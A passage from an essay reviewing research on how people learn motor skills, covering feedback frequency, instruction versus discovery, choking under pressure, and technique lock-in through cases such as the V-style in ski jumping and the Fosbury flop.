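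Butki and Hoffman's putting result fits this description, but the wider evidence is much less clear. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants. They found no significant effect of less frequent feedback, whether during practice, soon after it or after a delay. They also judged the studies to be far too small.

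A preregistered analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, focused on the retention tests. Most of the 74 eligible articles lacked some of the necessary data, so the analysts could calculate effects for only 37 studies. Less frequent feedback had an advantage of 0.06 standard deviations on immediate tests and 0.21 on delayed ones. The difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but it could easily be chance (p = 0.47). McKay and Ste-Marie also reported only trivial effects of feedback frequency in a golf-putting experiment.

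These results don't refute the guidance hypothesis, because small studies can miss a real effect. McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2025) estimated that the average study in a related set, on motivation in motor learning, had a 6 per cent chance of detecting the effect being tested. But there is only weak evidence for the dependence on feedback that textbooks describe as a basic principle. Even if it were real, it would not favour outcome supervision over process supervision, because feedback on every result could make a learner just as dependent as feedback on every step.

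### When instruction helps

Ong, Bowcock and Hodges (2010) produced some of the clearest evidence in favour of instruction. They taught people to throw a Frisbee, giving some learners technical advice worded in terms of their bodies and others advice worded in terms of the movement's effects. Within each group, some received the advice early in practice and others late. *Avoid body-focused instructions, especially early in practice*, a summary from the University of British Columbia laboratory behind the study, gives an example of advice about effects, in which the learner is told to release the disc as though whipping a horse.

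Learners who received body-focused advice early improved more slowly than those who received it later or not at all, and they did worse under pressure. Advice about the movement's effects sped up learning and did no harm under pressure, whether it came early or late. Both kinds of advice told people how to throw, so supervising technique can't explain why the body-focused advice did harm. A larger literature, beginning with Masters's putting experiment, examines how skills hold up under pressure.

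Timing probably matters because a beginner has so much to attend to. Someone throwing a disc for the first time is already trying to aim, grip and let go at the right moment, and a rule about the elbow gives them one more thing to think about. After a few hundred throws, the same rule may be easy to follow. If so, instruction should help most when it gives the learner less to think about, as the image of a whip does by replacing several rules about the arm.

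Two experiments with uninstructed groups also suggest that instruction can help. In the first, which *The effectiveness of different attentional foci* also summarises, 60 male novices practised a short badminton serve over five days. Two days later, the group told to concentrate on feeling smooth and fluid scored 2.47 on average, the group told to concentrate on the racket 2.38, the group told to concentrate on the arm 2.05, and the group given no advice 1.87. The gap between the arm group and the uninstructed group is small compared with the spread of scores within the groups, so it may be due to chance, but there is no sign that concentrating on the arm did any harm.

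*The effect of internal and external focus of attention* reports a second, longer experiment, in which children aged 9 and 10 trained in the tennis groundstroke for eight weeks. On one test, the children given external-focus instructions improved more than the others, and those given body-focused instructions did no better or worse than those given none. On another test, both instructed groups did better than the uninstructed one. Neither test therefore showed that body-focused instruction was worse than no instruction.

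Instruction seems most useful when beginners are unlikely to find a workable technique on their own, as with the backhanded pitch, and when the advice is specific and doesn't make them focus on their own limbs. It seems most likely to do harm when it is about the body and comes at the very start. These conclusions rest on a handful of small experiments, and the focus studies disagree for unexplained reasons, so there are probably exceptions.

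### Final performance after a few days of practice

This research gives little support to the claim that step supervision lowers final performance. Wulf and Weigelt found that instruction made learning worse, and Ong and colleagues found the same for early advice about the body. But in Hodges and Lee's study, learners given specific instructions retained the movement as well as those who learned by discovery, and the children who received tennis instruction did as well as the uninstructed children or better. The large meta-analyses of focus can't be used to compare instruction with no instruction, because Chua and colleagues left uninstructed groups out of their calculations and McKay and colleagues reanalysed the same comparisons.

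Almost none of these experiments measured how good people eventually became. The Frisbee throwers practised for two days. In *Looking to Learn Better*, which found no effect of focus on accuracy, 36 dart novices in groups of seven to ten made 150 training throws each over three days. Even the tennis study covered only eight weeks. A retention test a day or two later can't show what level a beginner will reach after years of practice. Advice that speeds up learning during the first 150 throws could still limit that level, and any early slowdown caused by advice could have disappeared by then.

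## Does a skill learned from rules fail under pressure?

Even if instruction does beginners no harm over a few days of practice, it may leave them with a skill that breaks down in competition. Psychologists call this *choking*. *Choking Under Pressure* (DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) defines it as performing worse than one's skill would predict when the pressure to do well is greatest, so a weak golfer who putts as poorly as usual in a tournament hasn't choked.

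### How rules could undo a skill

The idea of reinvestment comes from *Implicit knowledge, stress and skill failure* (Masters, 1992), a doctoral thesis on golf putting experiments. The idea is based on a standard account of learning, in which a beginner controls a movement slowly and deliberately using rules, such as where to place the ball relative to the left foot. After enough practice, the movement becomes automatic, and the golfer stops consulting the rules but can still recall them.

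Now suppose the golfer badly wants to hole an important putt, and so starts attending to the stroke, recalls the old rules and tries to follow them. *Conscious motor processing and the pressure-performance relationship* (Sullivan, Uiga and colleagues, 2022) explains that such conscious control splits a movement that had been running as a whole into smaller units. The golfer has to manage each unit separately, which strains working memory and creates more opportunities for error.

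On this account, instruction would make a skill fragile by giving people rules to reinvest, so the skill of people who never learned any rules should decline less under pressure.

Sullivan and colleagues describe a baseball experiment by Gray that fits the early part of the sequence. Batters in a simulator hit worse under pressure but got better at reporting whether the bat was moving up or down when a tone sounded, which suggests they were paying more attention to the swing. The experiment doesn't show that they were applying rules, or that the extra attention caused the misses.

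### Too much attention or too little?

The main rival explanation is that pressure distracts people with worries about failing, which take up attention that the task needs. DeCaro and colleagues cite experiments in which pressure made people worse at mathematics problems that required them to hold intermediate results in mind, but not at problems they had practised until they could remember the answers. On this explanation, performers under pressure pay too little attention to what they are doing, rather than too much, as they would if reinvestment were the cause.

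DeCaro and colleagues proposed that both things happen, depending on the source of the pressure. They suggested that people monitor each step of their performance when they are being watched, but think about the money when they stand to win or lose some. To separate the two effects, they had 130 students learn to sort coloured shapes into two categories by trial and error. In one version, a single feature, such as the colour of a symbol, decided the category, and people solve this version by testing possible rules, which takes attention. In the other, three features jointly decided the category in a way that is hard to put into words, and people do best when they respond to overall similarity without looking for a rule.

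After a round without pressure, the researchers told some students that they could win $10 for themselves and a partner by improving their scores by 20 per cent, and that the partner, who was fictitious, had already improved. For other students, an experimenter stood behind a video camera and said that students and professors would watch the film. The prospect of money slowed learning of the simple rule but didn't affect learning in the version where verbal rules don't help. Being filmed slowed learning only in that version. The filmed students also relied more on verbal rules there, and those who relied on them most took longest to learn.

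In a further experiment with 37 students, a distracting letter task removed the harm from being watched. This is hard to explain if being watched had left students too little attention for the task. The researchers then trained 65 students to press keys in response to a moving square, without telling them that its positions followed a repeating sequence. Practice made the students faster on the sequence than on random positions. Being watched cut that advantage from about 10 per cent to 5 per cent, whereas the prospect of money had no effect. The overall difference between the three conditions was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), so this result needs repeating.

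Sorting shapes and pressing keys differ greatly from sport, and DeCaro and colleagues analysed only people who considered it at least moderately important to do well. But if the pattern holds for movement, an audience studying a golfer's technique is more likely to disrupt an automatic stroke than a prize for holing the putt.

### Forty beginners and a false golf expert

Masters tested reinvestment on 40 people new to putting, in five groups of eight. They putted up a slope from 150 centimetres, 100 times a day for four days. On the fifth day they took a test of another 100 putts.

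One group read instructions from golf coaching books before each day's practice. Two groups got no instructions and had to call out a random letter whenever a metronome clicked, at first every 1.5 seconds and later every second. This left them little attention for working out rules about putting. The remaining two groups got neither instructions nor a second task, and tried to improve by discovery, using the result of each putt as feedback.

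Masters made the test stressful for three of the groups. Everyone had been promised £12, but these participants were now told that a golf expert's verdict could raise the sum to £15 or cut it to £1. The supposed expert, a man in a golf pullover whom the experimenter falsely described as a former British Open player, went behind a one-way mirror. He could then leave by a hidden exit while a recording of occasional coughs made it seem that he was still watching. Everyone received £12 in the end.

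| Practice | Test | Putts holed, compared with day four |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching instructions | Stress | Fewer, but not significantly |
| No instructions, calling letters | Stress, no letters | More |
| No instructions, calling letters | No stress, no letters | More |
| No instructions | Stress | Fewer, but not significantly |
| No instructions | No stress | More |

Afterwards, participants wrote down everything they thought important for a good putt, and Masters counted the statements about technique. People who had read the instructions listed the most, while those who had called out letters listed far fewer than those who had only practised, so the letter task did limit the rules people picked up.

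The main analysis compared the change in score from the fourth day to the test. The two stressed groups with plenty of rules did significantly worse on this measure than the other three groups combined (t(35) = 3.63, p = 0.001). But neither of the two declined significantly on its own, and Masters described the declines as trends. Two of the three comparison groups were under no stress, so part of the difference may come from their continued improvement. And nobody who read the instructions took the test without stress, so we can't tell how they would have putted without it.

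The people who had neither instructions nor letters to call matter most for the question of supervision. They saw only where the ball went, but they formed rules of their own, and under stress their scores changed just as the instructed group's did (t(35) = 0.11). Feedback on results alone neither made their learning implicit nor protected their performance under stress. With eight people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about one standard deviation, but it provides no evidence that the coaching instructions made anyone more fragile than discovery did.

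The letter task did seem to protect people under pressure, but those who called out letters generally putted worse during practice. On the fourth day, the letter group that was about to face stress holed significantly fewer putts than the uninstructed group that was also about to face it. Masters had kept people from forming as many rules by making practice harder, which few coaches would want to do even for four days.

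The stress was also mild, and the participants were still beginners. Average heart rates in the stressed groups rose by only three or four beats a minute. By the fourth day participants were holing 42 per cent of their putts, whereas Masters cites 78 per cent for good club golfers at the same distance on an artificial surface, though without the steep slope. Masters acknowledged that 400 putts are too few to make a stroke fully automatic. Reinvestment theory is about how automatic movements are disrupted, so beginners provide a weak test of it.

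### Did the letter task itself protect people?

The people who had been calling out letters no longer had to during the test. Mullen, Hardy and Jones objected in *Knowledge and conscious control of motor actions under stress* (1996) that these people may have kept improving under stress because their task had become easier. Masters had evidence for such an effect from a second putting study, and concluded that scores jump when a second task ends because people have more attention to spare.

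The original design partly addresses the objection. Both groups that had called out letters stopped doing so at the test, and they improved by about the same amount even though only one of them faced stress. If stress had done much harm, the stressed group should have improved less. But with only eight people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate harm.

Mullen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32 people in four groups, and this time one group kept doing the second task during the stressful test. Both groups that had learned with a second task kept improving under stress, but the instructed group did not. The researchers had predicted that the group still doing the second task would suffer as much as the instructed group, and they concluded that the result supported Masters.

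It rules out relief as the whole explanation, but it leaves another open. A second task during the test may stop people from thinking about their technique, whatever they learned earlier, as the letter task in DeCaro and colleagues' experiment seems to have done. So the second task may have protected the group that kept it during the test, while the group that dropped it may have benefited from the relief. Practising with a second task could also train people to putt with little attention to spare, which would help them if pressure harms performance by distracting them. Both accounts of choking can therefore explain why these learners coped.

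### Ways to learn with fewer rules

Calling out letters is an example of *dual-task learning*, in which a second task occupies the learner's working memory during practice. Garnaas and van den Tillaar (2024), in *Comparison of Effects of Implicit versus Explicit Learning of a Novel Skill*, tested a gentler version with 44 children learning a front flip at a gymnastics club. Half heard technical instructions after each attempt, such as to jump high and grab their knees. The other half got no feedback and had to solve a sum, such as 31 + 19, while they ran and jumped. Both groups practised with equipment that shaped the movement without words, including a box that made them jump higher and hoops spaced to make them run faster.

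After four half-hour sessions, the two groups had improved by similar amounts. Six months later, without further practice, the instructed children had lost 2.1 points on a 15-point scale and the others had lost 1.0. Other gymnasts watched every test to create some pressure, so the study can't separate the effect of pressure from ordinary forgetting. The researchers also didn't ask what rules the children knew. But the study does show that children can learn a fairly complex movement about as well without being told how to do it, if the equipment guides them.

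In *analogy learning*, the teacher replaces a set of rules with one image. Kal, Prosée and colleagues (2018), in *Does implicit motor learning lead to greater automatization of motor skills*, give the example of shooting a basketball as if putting cookies into a jar on a high shelf. Cabral, in *The Effects of Implicit Learning, Practicing with the Expectation of Teaching*, describes a putting experiment that used an analogy to prevent choking. Earlier studies had found that people who expect to teach a skill learn it better but choke under pressure, perhaps because they collect rules to pass on. In this experiment, people who expected to teach got worse from a low-pressure test to a high-pressure one if they had learned from a list of instructions, but not if they had learned from an analogy.

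The researchers published the design before they ran the experiment and planned for at least 148 participants, far more than in the early putting studies, so this is some of the better evidence that rules can cause choking. But studies of this kind often compare a single analogy with up to a dozen instructions, so the amount of information may matter as much as its form.

An analogy, such as the image of a whip in the Frisbee study, is still instruction in technique. If analogies prevent choking, a teacher can prescribe a technique without making it likely to fail under pressure.

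*Error-reduced learning* makes practice so easy that the learner has little to correct. A golfer might begin with very short putts and gradually move back. People who rarely miss have less reason to invent theories about what went wrong. In 2001, Maxwell, Masters and colleagues found that learners who had made few errors in practice still putted well while doing a second task, whereas those who had made many got worse. Jackson, Ashford and Norsworthy (2006), in *Attentional Focus, Dispositional Reinvestment, and Skilled Motor Performance Under Pressure*, count such work among the extensions of Masters's finding, although performing well during a second task is not the same as performing well under pressure.

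### Do implicit learners do better overall?

Kal and colleagues reviewed 25 trials that compared implicit with explicit learning of sports skills. They looked at how automatic the skills had become. Researchers usually measure this by adding a second task after training. If someone can dribble a ball just as well while counting backwards, the dribbling probably needs little conscious control.

Of the 39 comparisons in these trials, 28 showed no difference between the groups, nine favoured implicit learning on at least one measure, and two favoured explicit learning. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 15 times, even if every comparison were independent. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as unclear throughout, because the trial reports left out so much about how the trials were run, and decided against calculating an average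 effect. They also counted advice with an external focus as implicit learning, which not every researcher would do.

The lack of a difference is more informative because these studies mostly covered early learning. Kal and colleagues expect explicit learners to catch up eventually, because long practice makes their movements automatic too. Any advantage of implicit learning should therefore be largest after short training, yet most comparisons found none.

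Tests under pressure look more favourable to implicit learning. *Performance Under Pressure in Sport* (Schweickle, Appaneal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a meta-analysis by Cabral and colleagues, covering ten studies, found a medium-sized benefit of implicit learning for performance under pressure. Most participants were novices learning something new. Schweickle and colleagues, who wrote the position statement of Australia's professional body for sports scientists, still recommend implicit methods, particularly for young athletes developing their skills.

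The detailed results of that meta-analysis fit the idea that rules are fragile less well than its main result does. Cabral's dissertation reports that people who had learned implicitly did better under high pressure than under low pressure, while the comparison groups did about equally well under both, so on average the comparison groups did not choke. The implicit learners' improvement still needs explaining, and some of it could come from no longer having to do a second task or from extra practice between the tests.

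Barzyk and Gruber found three studies that compared implicit with explicit learning of golf putting. None found a significant advantage for either method, but the estimated effects were considerable, so the studies may have been too small to confirm a real difference.

### Does conscious control cause the failure?

Even if implicit learners cope better, reinvestment may not be the reason. Sullivan and colleagues, including Masters, reviewed 29 studies that put people under pressure and measured how much they consciously controlled their movements. The reviewers excluded experiments that manipulated how people learned, to isolate the effect of pressure.

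Pressure made people control their movements more consciously in 64 per cent of the 56 results, which is reasonable support for this part of the theory. The figure was only 48 per cent for sports tasks, but higher for everyday activities such as standing and walking. Performance got worse in 53 per cent of 80 results, so pressure often doesn't cause choking.

The theory also requires that performance suffer in the same people whose conscious control increases. Only six studies had checked this, and they found such a link in five of 12 results (42 per cent). In sport, the figure was 20 per cent. Two studies went further and tested whether conscious control statistically accounted for the effect of pressure on performance. Englert and Oudejans found that distraction, not conscious control, accounted for the effect in tennis serving. Cooke and colleagues found that effort and heart rate accounted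 for it in golf putting.

The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that conscious control causes people to fail under pressure. Their method may understate the evidence, because it counts the results that support a claim but ignores effect sizes, and the average study had only 30 participants. They also mention two experiments that supported the mechanism but were excluded by their rules. Even so, after three decades of research, there is little direct evidence for the theory's central causal step.

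### Are some people more prone to reinvest?

Masters suspected that some people are more inclined than others to take conscious control, and helped develop the Reinvestment Scale, a questionnaire to identify them. Most of its 20 questions concern general habits of mind. According to Jackson and colleagues, twelve come from an existing questionnaire on self-consciousness, seven ask about dwelling on emotional events, and one asks about indecision.

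In the first test of the scale, people practised tracing a path with a rod until they had almost stopped improving, and then did it under stress. They became much more anxious, but neither high nor low scorers got worse. Masters suggested that the task was too simple to prompt reinvestment and switched to golf putting, where high scorers were more likely to fail. Among university tennis and squash players, high scorers also had more of a reputation for choking with people who knew their play. That study had only 24 players, and reputation is a less direct measure of choking than a performance score.

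Jackson and colleagues tested the scale on experienced field hockey players, who dribbled a ball around cones while being filmed, supposedly for a national training film. Pressure slowed the 14 high scorers by half a second more than the 14 low scorers. This difference disappeared when all the players had to attend to their hands or call out random letters. Reinvestment predicts this because the instructions either made everyone attend to the movement or prevented everyone from doing so.

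But pressure still slowed the players in both conditions. The researchers had expected it not to affect players who were already concentrating on their hands, because it should have had nothing left to disrupt. Pressure must have done some of its harm in another way, and distraction is an obvious candidate.

In 1984, however, Baumeister found that pressure did more harm to people with *low* scores on the self-consciousness questionnaire that later supplied most of the scale's items. He suggested that self-conscious people are used to performing while thinking about themselves. The two findings come from different tasks, but they make it hard to treat a high score as a reliable sign of a fragile skill.

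A later version of the scale has ten questions specifically about movement. In *Conscious monitoring and control (reinvestment) in surgical performance under pressure*, Malhotra, Poolton and colleagues (2012) gave this version to 31 medical students and trained them all to the same standard at moving small objects between pegs with keyhole surgery instruments. The researchers then asked the students to beat their best time. Low scorers sped up and high scorers did not, and the correlation between score and change in time was 0.46. The correlations with how far the students' hands moved and how many movements they made were weaker and not significant.

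The high scorers in this study did not choke, and they worked as fast as before. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that these participants may have cared more about moving correctly than about speed, and that might be a sensible preference in an operating theatre.

### Preparing for pressure

Besides removing rules, practising under pressure can also protect a skill. Jackson and colleagues describe two studies in which people who practised putting in front of a camera later did better under pressure than people who had practised unobserved. In another experiment, Cabral had one group practise a skill under mild pressure and another without it. The group that practised under pressure performed equally well in tests with low, mild and high pressure, while the other group got worse with each increase. Cabral also measured reinvestment, mental effort and whether people saw the test as a threat,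 but none of these explained the benefit.

Schweickle and colleagues report that training under pressure has a moderate average benefit. They advise coaches to increase the pressure gradually, not to use it too often, and to wait until athletes have learned the skill. A coach could then teach technique first, without hiding the rules, and prepare the athlete for competition afterwards.

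## Can a taught technique keep people from finding a better one?

Ski jumping resembles the example of the familiar and unfamiliar methods, because a jumper's score combines an outcome with a prescribed form. In *Sportification, Power, and Control*, Pfister (2007) explains that jumpers get 60 points for landing on the K-point, a kind of par for the hill, and gain points for each metre beyond it or lose points for each metre short of it. Five judges also give up to 20 points each for style. The highest and lowest marks don't count, so style is worth at most another 60 points.

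Until the 1980s, good style in ski jumping meant keeping the skis parallel. Then the Swedish jumper Jan Boklöv began spreading the tips of his skis into a V.

### Longer jumps, lower marks

Accounts of how Boklöv found the V differ. *V for Victory*, by the International Ski Federation (FIS, 2024), describes a botched training jump in which his skis moved apart and he flew 20 metres farther than usual. Holland's *Father of the V-Style* (2016) collects memories from people who competed with him or coached against him. One recalled Boklöv's coach explaining that Boklöv's feet naturally turned out. Another recalled Boklöv saying that he was short and could see better with his skis apart, and that at first only about one jump in ten was amazingly long.

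The V was still unreliable at the 1988 Winter Olympics. Olympedia lists Boklöv as 28th of 58 on the normal hill, with his first jump ranked 42nd and his second 15th.

The V also lowered Boklöv's style marks. A former coach of the US team told Holland that Boklöv seldom got more than 16 from a judge. Three judges' marks count, so if he got 16 from each and a rival got 18, he would lose 6 points per jump. At 2 points per metre, the present rate on normal hills, he would have to fly 3 metres farther to draw level. The parallel style therefore scores higher whenever the V adds less than 3 metres, which is the formal condition for lock-in expressed as a distance.

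Holland kept his skis parallel and won a World Cup event in Bischofshofen, Austria, in January 1989. Boklöv jumped 1.5 metres farther but finished third, 3.5 points behind. The extra distance earned him points, so his style marks must have been more than 3.5 points lower than Holland's. According to the Bangkok Post's *V for Victory*, Boklöv also outjumped the Finnish champion Matti Nykänen in Lahti in 1988 and lost.

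Even so, Boklöv won his first World Cup event in December 1988, won four more that season and finished as overall champion. For him, the penalty was too small to cancel the benefit of the better method.

### What the wind tunnel showed

In *Recent Findings Concerning Aerodynamic Effects in Ski-Jumping* (1990), the Leipzig researchers Mahnke and Hochmuth estimated how much farther jumpers would fly with their skis in a V. They suspended jumpers in a wind tunnel, measured lift and drag as the jumpers changed position, and used these forces to simulate whole flights on a normal hill. In the simulations, the V added about 13 metres for one jumper and between 5 and 7 metres for two others, compared with narrow, parallel skis. A fourth, top-class jumper already held his skis at an angle to the flight path, and he would have gained about 5 metres more with the V.

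Later work helped explain the gain. In *Performance and Biomechanics in the Flight Period of Ski Jumping* (2022), Zhang, Li and colleagues simulated the air around a single ski. When the ski points straight ahead, two long vortices form along its edges and rise away from it. When it points outwards, several vortices lie across its upper surface and lower the pressure there, which increases lift. The V also lets jumpers lean farther forward. But the V isn't the best position throughout the flight. Zhang and colleagues cite a scale-model study by Jin and others, in which one of the two best flights started with parallel skis and switched to the V after 1.3 seconds.

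At 2 points per metre, a gain of 5 metres adds 10 points, more than the 6-point penalty in the example. A jumper who had mastered the V would therefore score higher with it. A jumper still learning it might not, because judges penalized every V-style jump, but only some went farther. Mahnke and Hochmuth also found that leaning at too steep an angle could greatly shorten a V-style jump, and that the same posture worked better for some bodies than others.

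Someone in that position needs a reason to persist. Boklöv told the Bangkok Post that he was proudest of having kept going despite the judges and "against a lot of people's advice". According to one of Holland's contributors, his coach let him carry on because Boklöv was stubborn and didn't care about poor marks. Pfister mentions a Polish jumper, Mirosław Graf, who is said to have discovered the V in 1969. Graf's coaches reportedly tried to train it out of him, the judges gave him 15s and 16s, and the technique did not catch on.

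Experts also struggled to see what was good about the V. Two US team coaches watched a video of Boklöv's take-off six or seven times, and neither could tell why he went so far. Even without a list of approved positions, a coach who checked each part of that jump might still have marked it down.

### How the judges came round

Mahnke and Hochmuth asked FIS to change its rules on posture, arguing that jumpers would keep ignoring them. FIS had objected to the V-style at first. Pfister attributes the federation's change of mind in the early 1990s to the success of jumpers who used the style and the enthusiasm of spectators and the media.

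At the first ski-jumping event of the February 1992 Olympics, more than half of the 58 competitors used the V, including the top four. Sports Illustrated's *V Was for Victory* (1992) mentions the "superior style points" of the Austrians among them. The ski-jumping website Berkutschi dates the official change in marking to the following season, so some judges may have become more lenient toward the V before then.

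For *Comparison of Some Kinematic Flight Parameters of Ski Jumpers*, Jost filmed 30 leading jumpers at Planica, Slovenia, in 1990, when they used the parallel style, and another 30 in 1993, when they used the V. The later jumps were longer and got higher style marks. The jumpers and conditions had changed too, so we can't attribute all of the extra distance to the V, but by 1993 judges were clearly no longer marking jumpers down for using it.

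Recent guidance looks more like step checking. FIS's *Judging* (2015) lists deductions of 0.5 to 2 points for limited control in forming a "dynamic" flight position, and 0.5 to 1 point for asymmetrical or unsteady arms, and the same for legs. Jumpers can make these mistakes with their skis in any position. Greger and Loeng's *Retningslinjer for trekk iht. Rennreglementets artikkel 431* (2021) gives the same range for flight control in the 2021/22 season.

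Judges had resisted new techniques before the V. Pfister writes that calculations had shown before the First World War that jumpers would go farther if they bent forward, but judges thought the position ugly and deducted points. Jumpers set records with it in the 1920s and 1930s. In 1950, the Swiss jumper Andreas Däscher introduced a stretched position with his arms by his sides, which FIS did not recognise at first. It caught on after wind-tunnel tests confirmed its advantage. In each case, the prescribed form delayed or discouraged a better method without stopping it, and measurements of the outcome helped change what was prescribed.

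### The high jump, where form earns nothing

High jumpers have to take off from one foot, but otherwise they are judged only on the height they clear. Until the 1960s, many of them landed in sand or sawdust, so they used techniques that kept them from landing on their heads or backs. The leading technique was the straddle, in which the jumper rolls over the bar face down. Then foam landing areas made it safe to land on one's back.

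The American high jumper Dick Fosbury was never much good at the straddle, and while still at school he gradually worked out a way of going over the bar backwards. His coaches tried to interest him in the straddle, but their opinion of his form did not affect his results. He won the 1968 Olympics with a jump of 2.24 metres, and at the 1972 Games 28 of the 40 male high jumpers used his technique, the Fosbury flop. At least two other young jumpers, Bruce Quande in Montana and Debbie Brill in Canada, had independently developed similar techniques, which suggests that the landing areas had been the main obstacle.

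After the first big win with each technique, the flop didn't spread much faster than the V, even though nobody deducted points for it. The flop took four years to reach 70 per cent of the Olympic field, and the V took just over three years from Boklöv's first World Cup victory to pass 50 per cent. Style marks don't seem to have held the V back much once jumpers had seen someone win with it. They probably mattered more earlier, when a jumper had to accept low marks without knowing that the technique could win.

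This comparison is rough. The V's marks improved during those three years, and we have counts only from Olympic years. The flop may also have had a smaller advantage over the straddle than the V had over its own rival. A straddle jumper won the gold medal in 1972, and another, Vladimir Yashchenko, set a world record as late as 1978.

Both stories are also subject to selection bias, because people remember Boklöv and Fosbury for techniques that worked. If 20 jumpers had each tried a different odd position and 19 had landed short, only the twentieth would be remembered, and the judges' marks would have steered the other 19 back to something better. These cases show that a prescribed form can penalise a superior method, but we can't tell from them how often it does, or how often it keeps people from using a worse one.

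### Teaching runners a new style

Controlled experiments include the failures too. Running is convenient to study because researchers can measure economy, the amount of oxygen a runner uses at a given speed. A runner who uses less oxygen can usually hold a faster pace for longer.

*Effect of a global alteration of running technique on kinematics and economy* (Dallam, Wilber and colleagues, 2005) studied 16 male triathletes, randomly divided into two groups. One spent 12 weeks learning the Pose method, which prescribes a particular posture and sequence of movements, while the other kept its usual style. After the training, the Pose group took shorter strides and bounced less, but they used significantly more oxygen than before at the same speed, while the control group did not.

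A coach who looked only at the runners' form would have considered the training a success. Nicholas Romanov, who developed the method, was one of the researchers, so bias against it probably doesn't explain the result. But each group had only eight people, and 12 weeks may be too short to get used to a new way of running after years of practising another. The trial shows a prescribed technique making people less economical, which is part of lock-in. It doesn't show that they were stuck with the technique, because it didn't test whether they would have gone back to their old style if left alone.

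One reason for the result may be that experienced runners have already found a stride that suits them. Cavanagh and Williams (1982), in *The effect of stride length variation on oxygen uptake during distance running*, had ten runners take strides longer and shorter than usual at a fixed speed. On average, the runners used about 0.2 millilitres more oxygen per kilogram per minute at their own chosen stride than at the best one, a trivial amount. They didn't need to be told which stride was economical, because effort had given them feedback on the outcome over many miles of running.

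Beginners have had less of this feedback. *Stride frequency in relation to oxygen consumption in experienced and novice runners* (De Ruiter, Verdijk and colleagues, 2014) found that novices took about 8 per cent fewer strides per minute than was best for them, compared with about 3 per cent for trained runners. Experience seems to bring people closer to their best stride rate, but the trained runners may also have already been better suited to running.

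Coaching can help people who haven't found an economical technique on their own. In *Effect of step length optimization on the aerobic demand of running*, Morgan, Martin and colleagues (1994) selected runners whose natural step length was uneconomical. For three weeks, they used visual and audio cues to guide some of these runners towards the step length at which each had used the least oxygen. Those runners' step length moved closer to that target and they used less oxygen, even after the cues were removed.

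The researchers also prescribed a step, but unlike in the Pose trial, they chose it by measuring each runner's results. Mahnke and Hochmuth similarly recommended using the wind tunnel to find each ski jumper's best posture. A supervisor who knows that a prescribed step is better for a particular learner has little reason to worry about lock-in.

### Does variation help people find better movements?

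People can adopt a technique only after trying it at least once, even if by accident. Their movements vary a little from one attempt to the next. This variation could be a form of exploration, though engineers and coaches have often treated it as error to eliminate. If it is exploration, training that makes everyone's movements more alike might remove the accidents through which people discover better techniques.

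*Temporal structure of motor variability is dynamically regulated and predicts motor learning ability* (Wu, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people whose movements vary more learn faster. People repeatedly moved a hand towards a target without seeing its path. At first the researchers only recorded how the paths varied. Then they began rewarding paths that curved in a particular way, without explaining what the reward was for. People whose early movements had varied more in the rewarded direction learned the curve faster, and this variation predicted learning better than total variation did. The researchers found a similar relationship when people learned to resist a robot arm that pushed their hands off course.

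Later work makes it hard to turn this into general advice. In *The Statistical Determinants of the Speed of Motor Learning*, He, Liang and colleagues (2016) used a mathematical model to show that variability could speed up or slow down learning. Their experiments produced both effects, and when they pooled published studies, they found no overall relationship between variability and the speed of learning. Cardis, Casadio and Ranganathan (2018) artificially increased the variability of people's movements as they practised a virtual shuffleboard task. They give their finding in the title, *High variability impairs motor learning regardless of whether it affects task performance*.

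One way to reconcile these findings is to distinguish deliberate variation from random noise. If a golfer deliberately tries a slightly slower backswing and holes the putt, the golfer's brain can connect the change with the success. If a random twitch in the wrist produced the same putt, the golfer may not know what to repeat. Therrien, Wolpert and Bastian (2016) drew this distinction in *Effective reinforcement learning following cerebellar damage requires a balance between exploration and motor noise*. They concluded that people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement, learned more slowly from reward because so much of their variation was noise.

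This weakens the argument that uniform technique is bad because it reduces variation. Training may lose nothing by removing a twitch, but it would matter more if it stopped people from deliberately trying alternatives, as coaches did when they discouraged Graf's V.

### Success or failure, or the size of the error

The kind of outcome feedback also affects how people search. In many laboratory tasks, people reach for a target while researchers secretly rotate the cursor that represents the hand. With *error feedback*, people see how far and in which direction they missed. With *reward feedback*, they learn only whether they succeeded. Both are outcome supervision, because neither tells people how to move the arm.

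Error feedback usually works faster, since it shows which way to correct. With reward feedback, people who miss have to try something different and see whether it works, but what they learn may last longer. In *Overcoming Motor "Forgetting" Through Reinforcement of Learned Actions*, Shmuelof, Huang and colleagues (2012) first had everyone adapt to a rotated cursor using error feedback. Some people then switched to feedback only on success or failure, and they later retained more of the new movement than the others.

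Since both groups began with error feedback, this result supports combining the two kinds of feedback rather than withholding detail from the start. It also fits the earlier finding that practice scores can be misleading. It is weaker evidence about lock-in, because the task has one correct adjustment that all participants are looking for. An experiment on lock-in would need a task with an acceptable movement and a better one that differs substantially from it.

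### When people left alone get stuck

Walking provides such an experiment. People normally choose a step rate close to the one that uses the least energy. In *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) changed which rate that was by fitting people with motorised knee braces. The braces resisted movement more at some step rates than at others, so that people's usual rate no longer used the least energy.

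Most people kept walking at roughly their old step rate, even though each step gave them feedback about effort. The researchers then had them walk in time to a metronome, which took them through a range of faster and slower steps. When the metronome stopped, they settled near the new best rate without being told to, although it reduced their effort by less than 5 per cent.

This closely matches the test proposed earlier for distinguishing biased reward from missing exploration. The feedback had always favoured the better rate, but people lacked experience of it. In a follow-up, *How humans initiate energy optimization and converge on their optimal gaits* (2019), Selinger, Wong and colleagues found that some people began to adapt without help, and that these tended to be people whose steps naturally varied more. In this case, variation seems to have helped people escape an old habit.

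The metronome also prescribed how people moved, since it set exactly when each foot should land. It helped because it was temporary and had people try several step rates, after which they could choose their own. The novices who learned a backhanded pitch from a model also needed someone to show them a technique they weren't finding alone. Style judges, by contrast, kept deducting points from a jumper who had already found a better way to fly.

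## Do the rules people can state describe what their bodies do?

A coach who supervises technique may ask a player to explain a stroke, and the player's explanation may be clear but wrong. This is the human version of the fourth claim, that supervising steps can produce readable but unfaithful accounts. Catching a ball is a useful test case because most people can do it and researchers have a good idea of what information catchers use.

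### What good catchers get wrong

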